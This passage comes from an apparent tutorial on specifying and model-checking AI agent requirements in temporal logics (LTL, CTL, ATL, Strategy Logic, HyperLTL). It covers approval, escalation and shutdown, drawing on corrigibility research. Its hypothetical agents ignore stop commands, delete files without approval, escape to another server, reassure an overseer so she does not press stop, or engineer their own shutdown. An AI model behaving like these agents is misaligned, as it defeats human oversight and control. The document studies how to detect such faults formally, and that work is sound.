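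*Anumati* (2026) uses the specification language TLA+ to model how one agent obtains and renews consent to call another, with seven states. A model checker confirmed that, assuming weak fairness, outdated consent eventually leads to a new consent record. For systems already built, van Glabbeek and Höfner describe this kind of result as a conditional guarantee and say that "all bets are off" if the system does not behave fairly.

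### The same assumption in LTL and CTL

In LTL the assumption can go inside the formula. Katoen shows that φ is true on all fair paths exactly when fair → φ is true on all paths, so an ordinary LTL checker can do the work:

(FG asked → GF ¬asked) → G(asked → F ¬asked)

CTL does not allow a fairness assumption to be written as a premise of the requirement, because the formula, A(fair → φ), applies one path quantifier to a combination of two conditions on the same path. Strong and weak fairness also involve FG p, which has no CTL equivalent.

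The solution is to change what the quantifiers mean. In *Fairness in CTL* (Katoen, 2009), A means "on all fair paths" and E means "on at least one fair path". The user declares the fairness assumption separately from the formula. In the model checker NuSMV, a path is fair if every declared condition is true infinitely often on it (NuSMV, *FAIRNESS declarations*). Weak fairness fits this form because FG Φ → GF Ψ is equivalent to GF(¬Φ ∨ Ψ).

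For the agent with the waiting loop, declaring ¬asked makes AG(asked → AF ¬asked) true. Only a loop in which "asked" is always true could refute the formula. The one such loop is the step from ask to itself, and the checker excludes it because ¬asked is never true there. The declaration applies to every formula in the same run, including those with E, so EG asked is false in every state.

### Deadlines

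"Eventually" is a weak promise even when it holds, since an answer after ten years satisfies it. A deadline is more useful, and for a small number of steps we can write one in LTL by nesting X:

G(asked → X(¬asked ∨ X(¬asked ∨ X ¬asked)))

This requires every wait to end within three steps. To build an agent that satisfies it, we replace ask with three states, each labelled "asked". The agent enters the first from plan.

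| State | States that can come next |
|---|---|
| ask1 | ask2, granted, plan, stopping |
| ask2 | ask3, granted, plan, stopping |
| ask3 | granted, plan, stopping |

If no answer has come by ask3, the request expires and the agent returns to plan, as it would after a refusal. The longest wait is plan → ask1 → ask2 → ask3 → plan, so the deadline formula is true. It needs no fairness assumption because the agent cannot loop while it waits. G(asked → (¬delete W approved)) is also true because the agent can still reach a deletion only through granted.

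The deadline also turns a liveness property into a safety property. For the agent that can step from ask to ask, the finite run plan → ask → ask → ask → ask violates the deadline formula. A program that watches the agent could therefore detect the violation.

If the designer instead lets an expired request move from ask3 to granted, the agent deletes files when nobody answers. Both formulas remain true because the state granted is labelled "approved" however the agent got there. To expose the fault, the modeller has to give expired requests their own state, labelled "expired" instead of "approved", with a step to delete. The formula G(asked → (¬delete W approved)) then fails.

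In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), an irreversible call normally waits for human approval. If a formally verified skill (a package of instructions for an agent) has declared the call in advance, software approves it automatically and writes the same request and decision records as for a human approval. A formula about human approval therefore needs a label that shows whether a human or software approved the call.

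Published designs differ on the default. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) leaves it to the policy for each action. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) recommends denial when an approval request times out. It also makes denial the default for actions deferred for lack of context, and forbids them from proceeding on a timeout.

An approval can also arrive after the deadline, when the agent has moved on to other work. The formula G(approved → Y asked) requires the request to have been open one step before the approval took effect. The three-step agent satisfies this formula because only its three waiting states lead to the granted state. A real approval system has to discard late answers to match this behaviour.

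Counting steps measures time crudely because steps by other components also count towards the three-step limit. Metric temporal logic (MTL) instead attaches time intervals to the operators. With time in hours, a one-day limit is G(asked → F≤24 ¬asked). Timed CTL adds the same bounds to CTL, so the limit becomes AG(asked → AF≤24 ¬asked). Signal temporal logic also has bounded operators. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that it measures by how much a run satisfies a formula. It suits robots, whose sensors produce continuous signals.

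Models for timed logics are usually timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the 1990s. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all advance at the same rate. A step can reset a clock, and a guard can restrict a step to certain clock values. For the example agent, the step from plan to ask resets a clock x, and the expiry step from ask to plan has the guard x = 24. The guard allows the request to expire at 24 hours but doesn't force it to. To force expiry, the state ask needs the invariant x ≤ 24, which prevents the automaton from staying there any longer. Without the invariant, the agent can wait in ask forever, so the deadline formula is false.

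### Asking when unsure

"Ask if you are not sure you are authorised" is a requirement about the agent's information. Epistemic temporal logic adds an operator K for this. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, defines it through the agent's local state, meaning the information the agent can use when it chooses an action. Two situations are indistinguishable if the agent's local state is the same in both. K p is true if p is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. The requirement is then

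G(¬K authorised → ¬act)

In the first state of a two-state model, a human has approved the deletion but the message has not reached the agent. In the second, nobody has approved it. The agent has received nothing in either state, so its local state is the same in both. "Authorised" is true in the first state, but K authorised is false in both, so the formula forbids the agent to act even where it has permission. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that has lost its connection to the bank. It refuses to pay a customer with plenty of money because it cannot distinguish her from a customer with none.

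The plain rule G(act → authorised) does not mention knowledge, but Moses proves that it often has the same effect as a rule requiring the agent to know it is authorised when it acts. Suppose the agent's local state determines whether it acts, and that this local state is the same in two global states, but the agent is authorised only in the first. If it acts in the first, it also acts in the second and breaks the rule. To obey the rule, the agent must therefore act only when it knows it is authorised. The argument extends to an agent that chooses at random, provided that the model includes every choice it might make.

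The formula with K is still useful for checking the model. A modeller might mistakenly let the agent act in the first state but not in the second. The plain rule is true of this model, but no program could behave that way, because it would have to react to an approval it has not received. The formula with K is false in this model, so checking it reveals the mistake.

An agent's knowledge in this sense depends on which states the model contains. If every approval message is genuine, K authorised becomes true when the message arrives. If we add a state in which an attacker forged an identical message, K authorised stays false even after a genuine message arrives, and the agent is not permitted to act until it can tell the two apart.

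K is different from the confidence that a language model reports. Whatever an agent knows is true, because K covers the current state, but a model can be 99% confident and wrong. Moses also stresses that the definition is external, so the agent need not compute what it knows, and even a light switch can "know" that its lamp is off. Confidence is an output of the policy, and policies differ between models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured when language models hand a decision to a human, on tasks with two possible predictions. The implicit thresholds for escalating differed by 38 percentage points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and by 25 points between two sizes of Qwen3.5. The paper found no way to predict a model's threshold from its architecture or scale. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the behaviour, as did extended thinking combined with a statement of the costs.

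A model can still include a rule based on confidence, such as the first condition in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The modeller adds a label, "unsure", that can be true or false at any time. The checker can then confirm that the modelled agent always asks before acting when unsure, but not that the real agent is unsure when it should be.

### An agent that always asks

Like the approval formulas, the escalation formulas are true of an agent that never acts. Suppose granted leads back to plan instead of to delete, and somebody answers every request. The agent can then ask and receive approval forever without violating the formulas in the table or the formula with K. One more response formula excludes it:

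G(approved → F(delete ∨ stop))

After an approval, the agent must carry out the deletion unless a stop command comes. The original agent satisfies this, since delete and stopping are the only states that can follow granted. The altered agent fails on the loop plan → ask → granted → plan. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval updates the system's state but does not itself authorise the action. The policy engine evaluates the action again and may still deny it, so the formula for such a system must also allow the wait to end in denial.

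An agent that asks before reading every harmless file, and then reads it, still passes. To exclude that behaviour, the requirement has to say when the agent may ask as well as when it must:

G((asked ∧ Y ¬asked) → Y trigger)

A new request may begin only if the trigger was true one step earlier. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also includes this condition, because it is an "if and only if".

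This formula is only as selective as its trigger. If most actions are irreversible, an agent can obey it and still become what Tallam calls an "approval-generating machine" that exhausts human attention. Tallam proposes to measure the share of actions that go to a human and keep it within a target band. LTL cannot express this requirement because its formulas do not calculate proportions. A fixed limit on open requests is easier to express because a finite model can count up to it. AARM sets such a limit by requiring the system to deny further actions once too many deferred actions are waiting in a session.

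## Writing requirements for stopping on command

The formula G(stop → G ¬delete) forbids deletions after a stop command, but it does not require the agent to turn off. An agent that hung forever in the state stopping would delete nothing and so satisfy it. The five candidate requirements below are about turning off itself. They use the label "off", which is true only in the state off. (What should count as off when an agent has passed work to other programs is a harder question.)

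| Requirement | What it demands | Example agent | Faulty variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(stop → F off) | every stop command eventually leads to off | true | false |
| AF off | every run reaches off, whether or not anyone asks | false | false |
| AG EF off | off can be reached from every state the agent can get into | true | true |
| ¬off W stop | the agent does not turn off before a stop command | true | true |
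| G(off → G off) | once off, the agent stays off | true | true |

AG EF off is true of both versions, although the faulty variant can ignore every stop command. On the run plan → stopping → delete → stopping → delete → …, the operator presses stop repeatedly, and the agent deletes something after each press. This run violates G(stop → F off). AG EF off still holds because the step to off is available each time the agent is in stopping, so an engineer who read the formula as "we can always turn it off" would approve the faulty variant.

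The mistake can be a single letter. The CTL form of G(stop → F off) is AG(stop → AF off), which is false of the faulty variant, but AG(stop → EF off) is true of it. Laroussinie (2010) illustrates this with a similar pair of formulas in an overview of logics for games.

AF off is false for both versions because the agent may plan forever. The formula requires every run to end, so it suits an agent with a limited lifetime but not one that should work until someone stops it.

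The formula ¬off W stop rules out unrequested shutdown, such as an agent exiting to avoid a task. It restricts the agent only until the first stop command, so an agent that ignored that command could later exit unasked without violating the formula. This gap doesn't matter for an agent that obeys its first command and then stays off. If the owner may restart the agent, G(off → G off) is too strict because it requires the agent to stay off forever. G(off → (off W restart)) allows only a restart to end the off state, and G(restart → (¬off W stop)) renews the ban on unrequested shutdown after each restart.

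### What LTL and CTL each leave out

Suppose we remove every step into stopping from the example agent, so that nobody can stop it. The three LTL requirements in the table remain true, because no path contains a stop command or reaches off, but AG EF off becomes false. So although AG EF off is too weak to show that the agent obeys, it detects a missing stop button, which the LTL requirements do not.

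No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF off. The standard argument uses two small models. The first has a state called working, with no label, and a state called off. From working the agent can stay or move to off, and off leads only to itself. AG EF off is true of this model. The second model has only the state working and its loop, so AG EF off is false of it. But the second model's single path is also a path of the first. An LTL formula that is true of the first model is true on all its paths, including that one, so it is also true of the second model. A formula equivalent to AG EF off would have to be true of the first model and false of the second, which is impossible in LTL.

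A known theorem gives a quick test for other cases. If a CTL formula has any LTL equivalent, deleting its path quantifiers produces one. AG(stop → AF off) becomes G(stop → F off), which is equivalent to the original. AF AG ¬stop becomes FG ¬stop, which is not equivalent to the original, so AF AG ¬stop has no LTL translation.

CTL has gaps too, and one of them affects stop commands sent over an unreliable network. If a command can get lost, G(stop → F off) may be too much to ask, and a reasonable substitute is

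GF stop → F off

This requirement states that the agent must eventually turn off if stop commands keep coming forever. An agent that misses a few commands can satisfy it, but the faulty variant violates it because it can miss all of them. CTL cannot express this requirement, because replacing "off" with "false" in a CTL formula for it would give a CTL version of FG ¬stop, and none exists.

The proof that CTL cannot express FG p also compares pairs of models, but it needs infinitely many pairs. For every number n, there are two models that satisfy the same CTL formulas of length up to n, only one of which satisfies FG p. A CTL formula of length n therefore cannot be equivalent to FG p, because it has the same truth value in both models of the pair for n.

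CTL* contains both logics. Emerson and Halpern, in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), define it by letting A or E stand in front of any combination of temporal operators, where CTL allows only one operator after each quantifier. An LTL formula φ becomes Aφ, and every CTL formula is already a CTL* formula. The two halves of a shutdown requirement can therefore go into one formula:

A(GF stop → F off) ∧ AG EF off

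Emerson and Halpern's paper answered Leslie Lamport, who had argued that linear-time logic was better for concurrent programs, partly because the branching-time logic in his comparison could not express strong fairness. They replied that his result applied only to the two particular systems he had compared. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, since one usually wants properties that hold on all its paths. But some specifications, including a requirement that the agent can be turned off, must also guarantee that alternative paths exist.

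### Forcing the agent off

Like LTL and CTL, CTL* does not record who makes each choice. AF off is false of the faulty variant because A covers every run, including those on which the human never presses stop. EF off is true because E requires only one run that reaches off, and the agent can choose to exit. The owner wants something in between, namely that the human has a way to reach off that works whatever the agent does.

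ATL can express this. Its models are concurrent game structures. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines a concurrent game structure by a set of players, a finite set of labelled states, a list of the moves available to each player in each state, and a transition function. At every step all the players choose a move at the same time, and the transition function gives the next state for that combination of moves. A transition system is the special case with one player.

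The example agent becomes a game between a human, H, and the agent:

| State | Human's moves | Agent's moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | press, wait | think, request | stopping if the human presses, otherwise plan or ask, as the agent chooses |
| ask | press, approve, refuse | wait | stopping, granted or plan, as the human chooses |
| granted | press, wait | delete | stopping if the human presses, otherwise delete |
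| delete | press, wait | finish | stopping if the human presses, otherwise plan |
| stopping | wait | exit (in the faulty variant also delete) | off, or delete if the agent chooses it |
| off | wait | wait | off |

The game has the same steps as the original model, and in the four states where the agent is working, pressing always leads to stopping.

A strategy for a player gives a move for every finite sequence of states that the game may have gone through so far. Once the human has fixed a strategy, the agent's choices determine which path the game takes, and the paths that remain possible are the outcomes of the strategy. The formula

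⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off

is true in a state if the human has a strategy whose outcomes from there all reach off. We can read it as "the human can force off". The brackets can hold any set of players, who then choose their strategies together. With all the players inside, ⟨⟨H, agent⟩⟩ means the same as E, and with nobody inside, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as A, so ATL contains CTL.

To evaluate ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, a checker works backwards from off. In each round, it adds the states in which the human has a move that leads into the set already found, whatever the agent does. For the example agent, it starts with off and adds stopping, whose only successor is off. Then it adds plan, ask, granted and delete, because pressing leads from each of them to stopping. The formula is true in all six states, so AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, which means that the human can force off at every point in every run.

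For the faulty variant, the computation ends after the first state. The checker cannot add the state stopping, because the agent may choose delete there, and it cannot add any other state, because pressing leads only to stopping. The agent can alternate between stopping and delete for as long as the human keeps pressing. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is therefore false in plan, although EF off is true there.

Alur and colleagues call the two claims "collaborative possibility" and "adversarial possibility". They found the collaborative kind in an earlier verification of the Gigamax multiprocessor, which required that no processor stay permanently blocked from a memory cell. The CTL formula meant only that all the processors could cooperate to give the blocked one access. The corresponding ATL formula means that the blocked processor is guaranteed access whatever the other processors do.

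The game also shows that the stop button makes the faulty variant more dangerous, because stopping is the only state from which the agent can delete without approval. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬delete, which means that the human can prevent all deletions, holds for both versions. With the example agent, the human can do this by refusing every request or by pressing stop. With the faulty variant, the human must refuse every request and never press stop.

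ATL's requirement does not replace G(stop → F off), since each can be true without the other. Suppose the agent sometimes ignores a first press but always obeys a second. The human can force off by pressing twice, but a run with a single press violates G(stop → F off). Conversely, if the agent can lock the button before anyone presses it, G(stop → F off) may be true only because no stop command ever arrives, and then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false. (Whether an agent may influence the pressing of the button calls for requirements of its own.)

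### Fairness, larger systems and deadlines

A fairness assumption can make ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off true of the faulty variant. Alur and colleagues give a similar example in which a train needs a controller's permission to enter a crossing. Without a fairness assumption, the train cannot guarantee that it enters, because the controller can deny every request. Strong fairness lets the train guarantee entry, but weak fairness is not enough, because each denial closes the train's request and so interrupts the controller's chance to grant it.

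In the faulty variant, the agent can exit only from the stopping state, and it leaves that state whenever it deletes. Weak fairness therefore permits it to alternate forever without exiting. Strong fairness forces it to exit eventually if the human keeps pressing. But this is an assumption about the agent, and the check is meant to determine whether the agent will exit. An engineer might reasonably assume strong fairness for a network that loses some commands, but that assumption is hard to justify for a program that may be choosing to ignore them.

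A guarantee that some player can force a result also continues to hold when the system grows. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component on its own satisfies EF p, a larger system that contains it may not, because the other components can block the path. But if the component can force p against any environment, it can still do so inside the larger system. This favours a cut-off device that can force shutdown by itself. Adding agents later does not invalidate the proof, as long as the device works as modelled and the new agents cannot affect it in ways the model left out.

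A guarantee that the human can eventually force off may also allow too long a delay. Laroussinie describes timed versions of ATL, in which ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤5 off means that the human can force off within five units of time. In one of his examples with continuous time, a player avoids a state forever by acting repeatedly with no delay, so the opponent, who must wait a moment before moving, never gets a turn. A modelled agent could avoid shutdown in the same way, by performing infinitely many actions in an instant. No real agent can do this, so these games usually deny the win to a player who prevents time from advancing.

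### A human who cannot see the state

Because moves in a concurrent game are simultaneous, sometimes neither player can guarantee the outcome it wants. Suppose that at every step the agent chooses one of two servers to run on while the human chooses one to cut off, and the agent turns off if the choices match. The human cannot force the agent off, because the agent might always be on the other server, whatever sequence of cuts the human chooses. Nor can the agent force itself to stay on, since the human might guess correctly. Laroussinie makes the same observation about rock-paper-scissors, in which neither player can force a win or prevent a loss. A human who tossed a coin at every step would eventually turn the agent off with probability 1, but ATL strategies cannot use randomness.

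Now suppose the agent stays on the server where it started, but the human's screen does not show which one that is. If the human cuts the wrong server, the agent copies itself out of reach. The ordinary ATL formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in both starting states, because "cut left" works in one and "cut right" in the other. But the human cannot tell the states apart, and so does not know which server to cut.

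Imperfect information adds to the model a relation that lists which states look alike to each player. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) explains that strategies must then be uniform, meaning that a player has to make the same move in states that look alike to that player. The plan "cut whichever server the agent is on" is not uniform, so the human can no longer use it.

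*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) separates three readings of the formula that remain possible even when strategies must be uniform: the player has a strategy that works, the player knows that there is one (*de dicto*), or the player knows one that works (*de re*). If the agent is on the left server, the uniform strategy "always cut left" works, so the human has a strategy. The human also knows that some strategy works, because one does in either case, but does not know which one. For shutdown we want the *de re* reading, which requires a single strategy that reaches off from every state that looks to the human like the current one, and this game has no such strategy.

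If cutting the wrong server does no harm, the human can cut left, restore the server, and then cut right. This plan works from both states, but the human must remember the first cut because the screen looks the same both times. Memory makes a difference to ATL formulas only under imperfect information, where it also makes the general model-checking problem undecidable.

The example agent avoids these difficulties because the same command works in every state. "Press, whatever the screen shows" is a uniform strategy that needs no memory, and it forces the agent off from every state. If a system needs different shutdown procedures in different states, the operator depends on accurate information about the current state, which the agent itself may supply.

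The operator should also be able to see when the agent is off. In Alur and colleagues' version of ATL for incomplete information, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is well formed only if the human can observe every proposition in the goal, which here is just "off".

ATL normally allows strategies of any complexity, even ones that depend on ten thousand earlier states. An operator in an emergency needs a shorter strategy. Malvone describes "natural strategies", which are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action. The player follows the first rule whose condition is true. Variants of ATL limit the total size of the conditions, so a requirement can specify that the human must have a simple way to stop the agent.

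### Stopping an agent that keeps to its strategy

An owner usually wants the agent to pursue its task while the human keeps the ability to stop it. Let "task" stand for an LTL formula, such as F(asked ∨ stop), by which the agent eventually requests approval unless a stop command comes first. The obvious translation is

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(task ∧ G ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off)

This is a formula of ATL*, which extends ATL as CTL* extends CTL. It seems to mean that the agent has a strategy that achieves the task and always leaves the human able to force off. The formula is false of the faulty variant, even though the agent has such a strategy there, which is to request approval in plan and always exit from stopping.

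This is because each ATL operator discards the strategies chosen before it. When the checker reaches ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, the agent is no longer bound to the strategy from the outer operator. The human would have to force off against anything the agent might do, including deleting after every stop command, and cannot.

Adding the agent to the inner operator makes the formula too weak:

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩(task ∧ G ⟨⟨H, agent⟩⟩F off)

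The agent may now choose a new, cooperative strategy at the moment of shutdown. Suppose its task is to defy the human, G(stop → X delete). The agent never turns off under any strategy that achieves this task, but the formula is still true of the faulty variant because the agent could have switched to a strategy that exits. Laroussinie shows the same two failures for a server that should grant every client's requests. One formula requires each client to be able to force a grant from an uncooperative server, and the other lets the server choose a new strategy for each client.

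The repair is to remember strategies. In ATL with strategy contexts, the checker evaluates each formula together with a record of the strategies already in force. The operator ⟨·A·⟩ adds strategies for the players in A, replacing any they had before, and everyone else on the record keeps theirs. The requirement becomes

⟨·agent·⟩(task ∧ G ⟨·H·⟩F off)

For the faulty variant, this formula is true when the task is F(asked ∨ stop), because the human needs to overcome only the strategy the agent has chosen. It is false when the task is G(stop → X delete). Both results are what we wanted. But the formula requires only that a suitable strategy exists, and a particular agent may follow a different one. If nobody knows the agent's policy, AG ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is the safer requirement because it covers every strategy the agent could have.

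Strategy Logic goes further and gives strategies names. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it for two-player games. It has quantifiers over strategies, such as ∃x for "there is a strategy x", and a binding operator (a, x), which makes player a follow x. The requirement is then

∃x (agent, x) ∀y (H, y) (task ∧ G ∃z (H, z) F off)

The agent has a strategy x that achieves the task whatever strategy y the human follows. While the agent follows x, the human could at every point switch from y to some strategy z that leads to off. The agent follows x throughout because no later binding replaces it.

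The ∀y is needed because Strategy Logic allows temporal operators only once every player has a strategy, which leaves a single path. Knight and Maubert propose a version that restores the quantifiers A and E, which range over the paths consistent with the strategies fixed so far. The requirement then becomes ∃x (agent, x) A(task ∧ G ∃z (H, z) AF off). They prove that the two versions are equally expressive.

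Naming strategies also lets a formula make several players follow the same one, which suits a system that runs many copies of the same language model. Binding x to every copy requires them all to use the same rule for choosing actions, whereas ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off requires the human to have a strategy that works even if each copy behaves differently. Checking Strategy Logic takes far more computation than checking ATL because Strategy Logic is more expressive.

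Strategy contexts can also be combined with imperfect information. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) proves that the combination is decidable when each player in an inner operator observes at least as much as the players in the operators around it. In the requirement above, the human is in the inner operator and the agent in the outer one. The result therefore applies only if the human observes at least as much as the agent, and an overseer of an AI agent often observes less.

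## Writing requirements that the agent leave the stop signal alone

The formula G(stop → F off) is true of an agent that obeys every stop command, but also of one that persuades its overseer never to send one. Requirements that rule out the second agent come from research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that cooperates with people who try to correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposed five conditions on the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. This function assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent maximises its expected value. For each condition, the middle column below gives the closest requirement on behaviour.

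| What the utility function should do | Closest requirement on behaviour | Can we judge it one run at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| reward shutting down after a press | G(stop → F off) | yes |
| not reward preventing a press | the agent never makes a press less likely | no |
| not reward causing a press | the agent never makes a press more likely | no |
| reward building other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | G(stop → F alloff) | yes, if the model contains the new agents |
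| otherwise reward the normal task | G ¬stop → task | yes, if "task" is an LTL formula |

Here "alloff" is true when the agent and every agent it has built are off. A trace property is a requirement that each trace satisfies or violates on its own, and every LTL formula expresses one. The original fifth condition is not a trace property, because maximising an expected value means doing at least as well on average as every other policy.

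*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a shorter list of requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. The list does not cover other agents that the agent builds, and the requirement not to try to prevent or cause a press is again not a trace property.

### Why one run cannot settle it

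Suppose an overseer watches a disk monitor that the agent cannot touch. In each run, the monitor may show an alert, then the agent may send the message "all is well", and then the overseer either presses stop or lets the agent continue planning.

| Run | Monitor | Agent | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | alert | silent | presses |
| R2 | alert | sends the message | does not press |
| R3 | no alert | silent | does not press |
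| R4 | no alert | sends the message | does not press |

The overseer leaves the button unpressed in R3 because nothing is wrong, and in R2 because the message reassured her. With the example agent's original labels, R2 and R3 have the same trace, in which no label is ever true.

Labels for alerts and messages distinguish the two traces, but R2 alone doesn't show that the message influenced the overseer, because she might have ignored the alert anyway. To know that the message changed her decision, we also need R1, in which she stops a silent agent after the same alert.

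No trace property can express "the same evidence leads to the same presses". A system whose only run is R1 satisfies this requirement, and so does a system whose only run is R2, because neither has a second run to compare. Any trace property that both systems satisfy is true of R1 and of R2, so a system with both runs satisfies it too. But that system violates the requirement, because the message prevents a press.

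A modeller could instead ban deceptive messages with a trace property such as G ¬deceive, but would then have to label every kind of deception in advance. Soares and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalising deception in the utility function. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Comparing runs with HyperLTL

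A requirement on a set of runs taken together is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term in 2008, but computer scientists had studied examples long before (Finkbeiner, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, 2025). One example is non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that an observer with low security clearance see the same things as if a user with high clearance had done nothing. It is usually meant to keep secrets from leaking. For shutdown, the agent takes the place of the high-clearance user, and presses of the stop button take the place of what the observer sees.

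HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extends LTL with the quantifiers ∀π (for all traces π) and ∃π (there is a trace π). Each proposition carries the number of the trace it refers to, so stop₁ means that "stop" is true on π₁. CTL* also has quantifiers over paths, but it cannot compare two paths because only one is in scope at any point in a formula. The non-interference formula for the stop button is

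∀π₁ ∀π₂ (G(alert₁ ↔ alert₂) → G(stop₁ ↔ stop₂))

The formula requires any two runs with the same alerts to have the same presses. The system with all four runs violates it because R1 and R2 both have an alert but only R1 has a press. R3 and R4 agree, and the requirement doesn't apply to R1 and R3 because their alerts differ. If the overseer ignores messages from the agent, she also presses in R2, and the system satisfies the formula.

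In longer runs this version has a gap. Two runs may have the same alerts for a year, with a press in only one of them, and the formula excuses this if the alerts differ a day later. The weak until operator closes the gap:

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ((stop₁ ↔ stop₂) W ¬(alert₁ ↔ alert₂))

The presses in two runs must match for as long as the alerts have matched. A counterexample is now a pair of finite runs, which an engineer can compare to see what the agent did differently.

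The check must use the model with all the agent's options, including silence, because the formula can be true of a policy that prevents every press. For example, if the agent always sends the message, its only runs are R2 and R4, and the formula is true of them although the message prevents every press. If the formula is true of the full model, it is also true of every policy, as with LTL, because a formula with only ∀ quantifiers stays true when a policy removes runs.

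Choosing the evidence is harder. An overseer who presses stop because the agent has deleted the wrong folder is using the button as intended, but the formula counts this as interference if the monitor shows no alert. The modeller can allow it by adding the agent's deletions to the evidence, so that the formula compares only runs with the same alerts and deletions. Clarkson and colleagues do this for a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct but nothing else. But anything the modeller adds to the evidence becomes a permitted way for the agent to influence the overseer. The formula would then permit the agent to delete files to provoke a press, or to lie if its messages also count as evidence.

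### An overseer whose choices vary

A real overseer may press after one alert and ignore the next. The non-interference formula is then false even if the agent never says anything, because two silent runs with the same alert can differ. Two weaker formulas allow for this by using ∃. The simpler one adapts a property called noninference:

∀π₁ ∃π₂ G(¬message₂ ∧ (alert₁ ↔ alert₂) ∧ (stop₁ ↔ stop₂))

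Every run has a silent twin, with no messages but the same alerts and presses. The other adapts generalized noninterference, and here it compares only runs with the same alerts:

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃ (G(alert₁ ↔ alert₂) → G((message₁ ↔ message₃) ∧ (alert₂ ↔ alert₃) ∧ (stop₂ ↔ stop₃)))

For any two runs with the same alerts, some mixed run has the messages of the first and the presses of the second. In longer runs, messages can be compared only up to the first press, because an agent that is off sends none. The table shows the verdicts for four overseers, none of whom presses without an alert.

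| After an alert, if the agent is silent | After an alert, if it sends the message | Same presses (∀∀) | Silent twin (∀∃) | Mixed run (∀∀∃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always presses | always presses | true | true | true |
| always presses | never presses | false | false | false |
| may or may not press | never presses | false | true | false |
| may or may not press | may or may not press | false | true | true |

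The silent-twin formula misses the influence on the third overseer. This overseer sometimes doesn't press after silence, so the run with a message has a silent twin, even though the message rules out a press. The mixed-run formula detects the influence because no run combines the message with a press.

Formulas with ∃ also give weaker assurance. The fourth row may describe an overseer who is unpredictable, or it may only reflect that the modeller doesn't know how she decides. If she always presses after silence and never after a message, her behaviour is among the possibilities in the fourth row, yet it violates the formula that was true there. As with E in CTL, a proof about an over-approximation (a model that allows extra runs) does not carry over to the real system, which may lack the run that made the ∃ formula true. Finkbeiner also notes that each alternation between ∀ and ∃ makes checking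 much more computationally demanding.

Even for an unpredictable overseer, possibility is a crude measure. Thornley's formal setting gives the agent three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The probabilities of a press are g, f and h respectively, with f < g < h. Suppose an alert leads to a press with probability 0.9 if the agent is silent and 0.1 if it sends the message. Both outcomes remain possible in both cases, so the mixed-run formula is true. The probabilistic requirement is

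P(F stop | alert, silent) = P(F stop | alert, message)

and more generally, any two policies of the agent must give the same probability of a press for the same evidence. Since nobody can measure probabilities exactly, a practical version would allow a small difference. HyperLTL has no probabilities. Clarkson and colleagues left them to future work, and Finkbeiner's survey discusses later extensions that include them. Thornley's f, g and h are the agent's own beliefs, whereas this requirement needs the overseer's actual behaviour, so the modeller needs data about how people respond to alerts and messages.

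A specification can also express influence in terms of what would have happened otherwise. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) combines LTL with knowledge and with an operator for "if p had been true, q might have been true". The operator is evaluated on the runs where p is true that are most similar to the actual run. It suits questions such as whether the overseer might have pressed if the agent had stayed silent, and model checking remains decidable. But the modeller has to define which runs count as most similar, and the verdict depends on that definition.

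### Removing the incentive

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to influence the button. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps working and 4 if someone shuts it down. It will then pay a small cost to prevent a press. If shutdown is worth 15, it will pay to cause one. Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction to the utility of shutdown so that both cases are worth the same. For a first action a, the correction is

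f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

where U_N is the utility function for normal work, U_S is the one for shutdown, and E is the expected value. In the example the correction is +6 or −5, and shutdown is worth 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected agent shuts down after a press, and that it will not sacrifice any of its expected utility from normal work to change the probability of a press.

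They also found two failures. In the first, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery will not make even the slightest sacrifice to make the machines obey the stop button, because the correction makes up for whatever the agent loses by shutdown. Checking G(stop → F alloff) would find this fault.

In the second failure, the agent arranges for its own stop button to be pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the stop button after tails. Then the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. The non-interference formula detects this if the coin counts as outside evidence, because the button is pressed after tails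 in a run where the agent built the arm but not in a run where it didn't.

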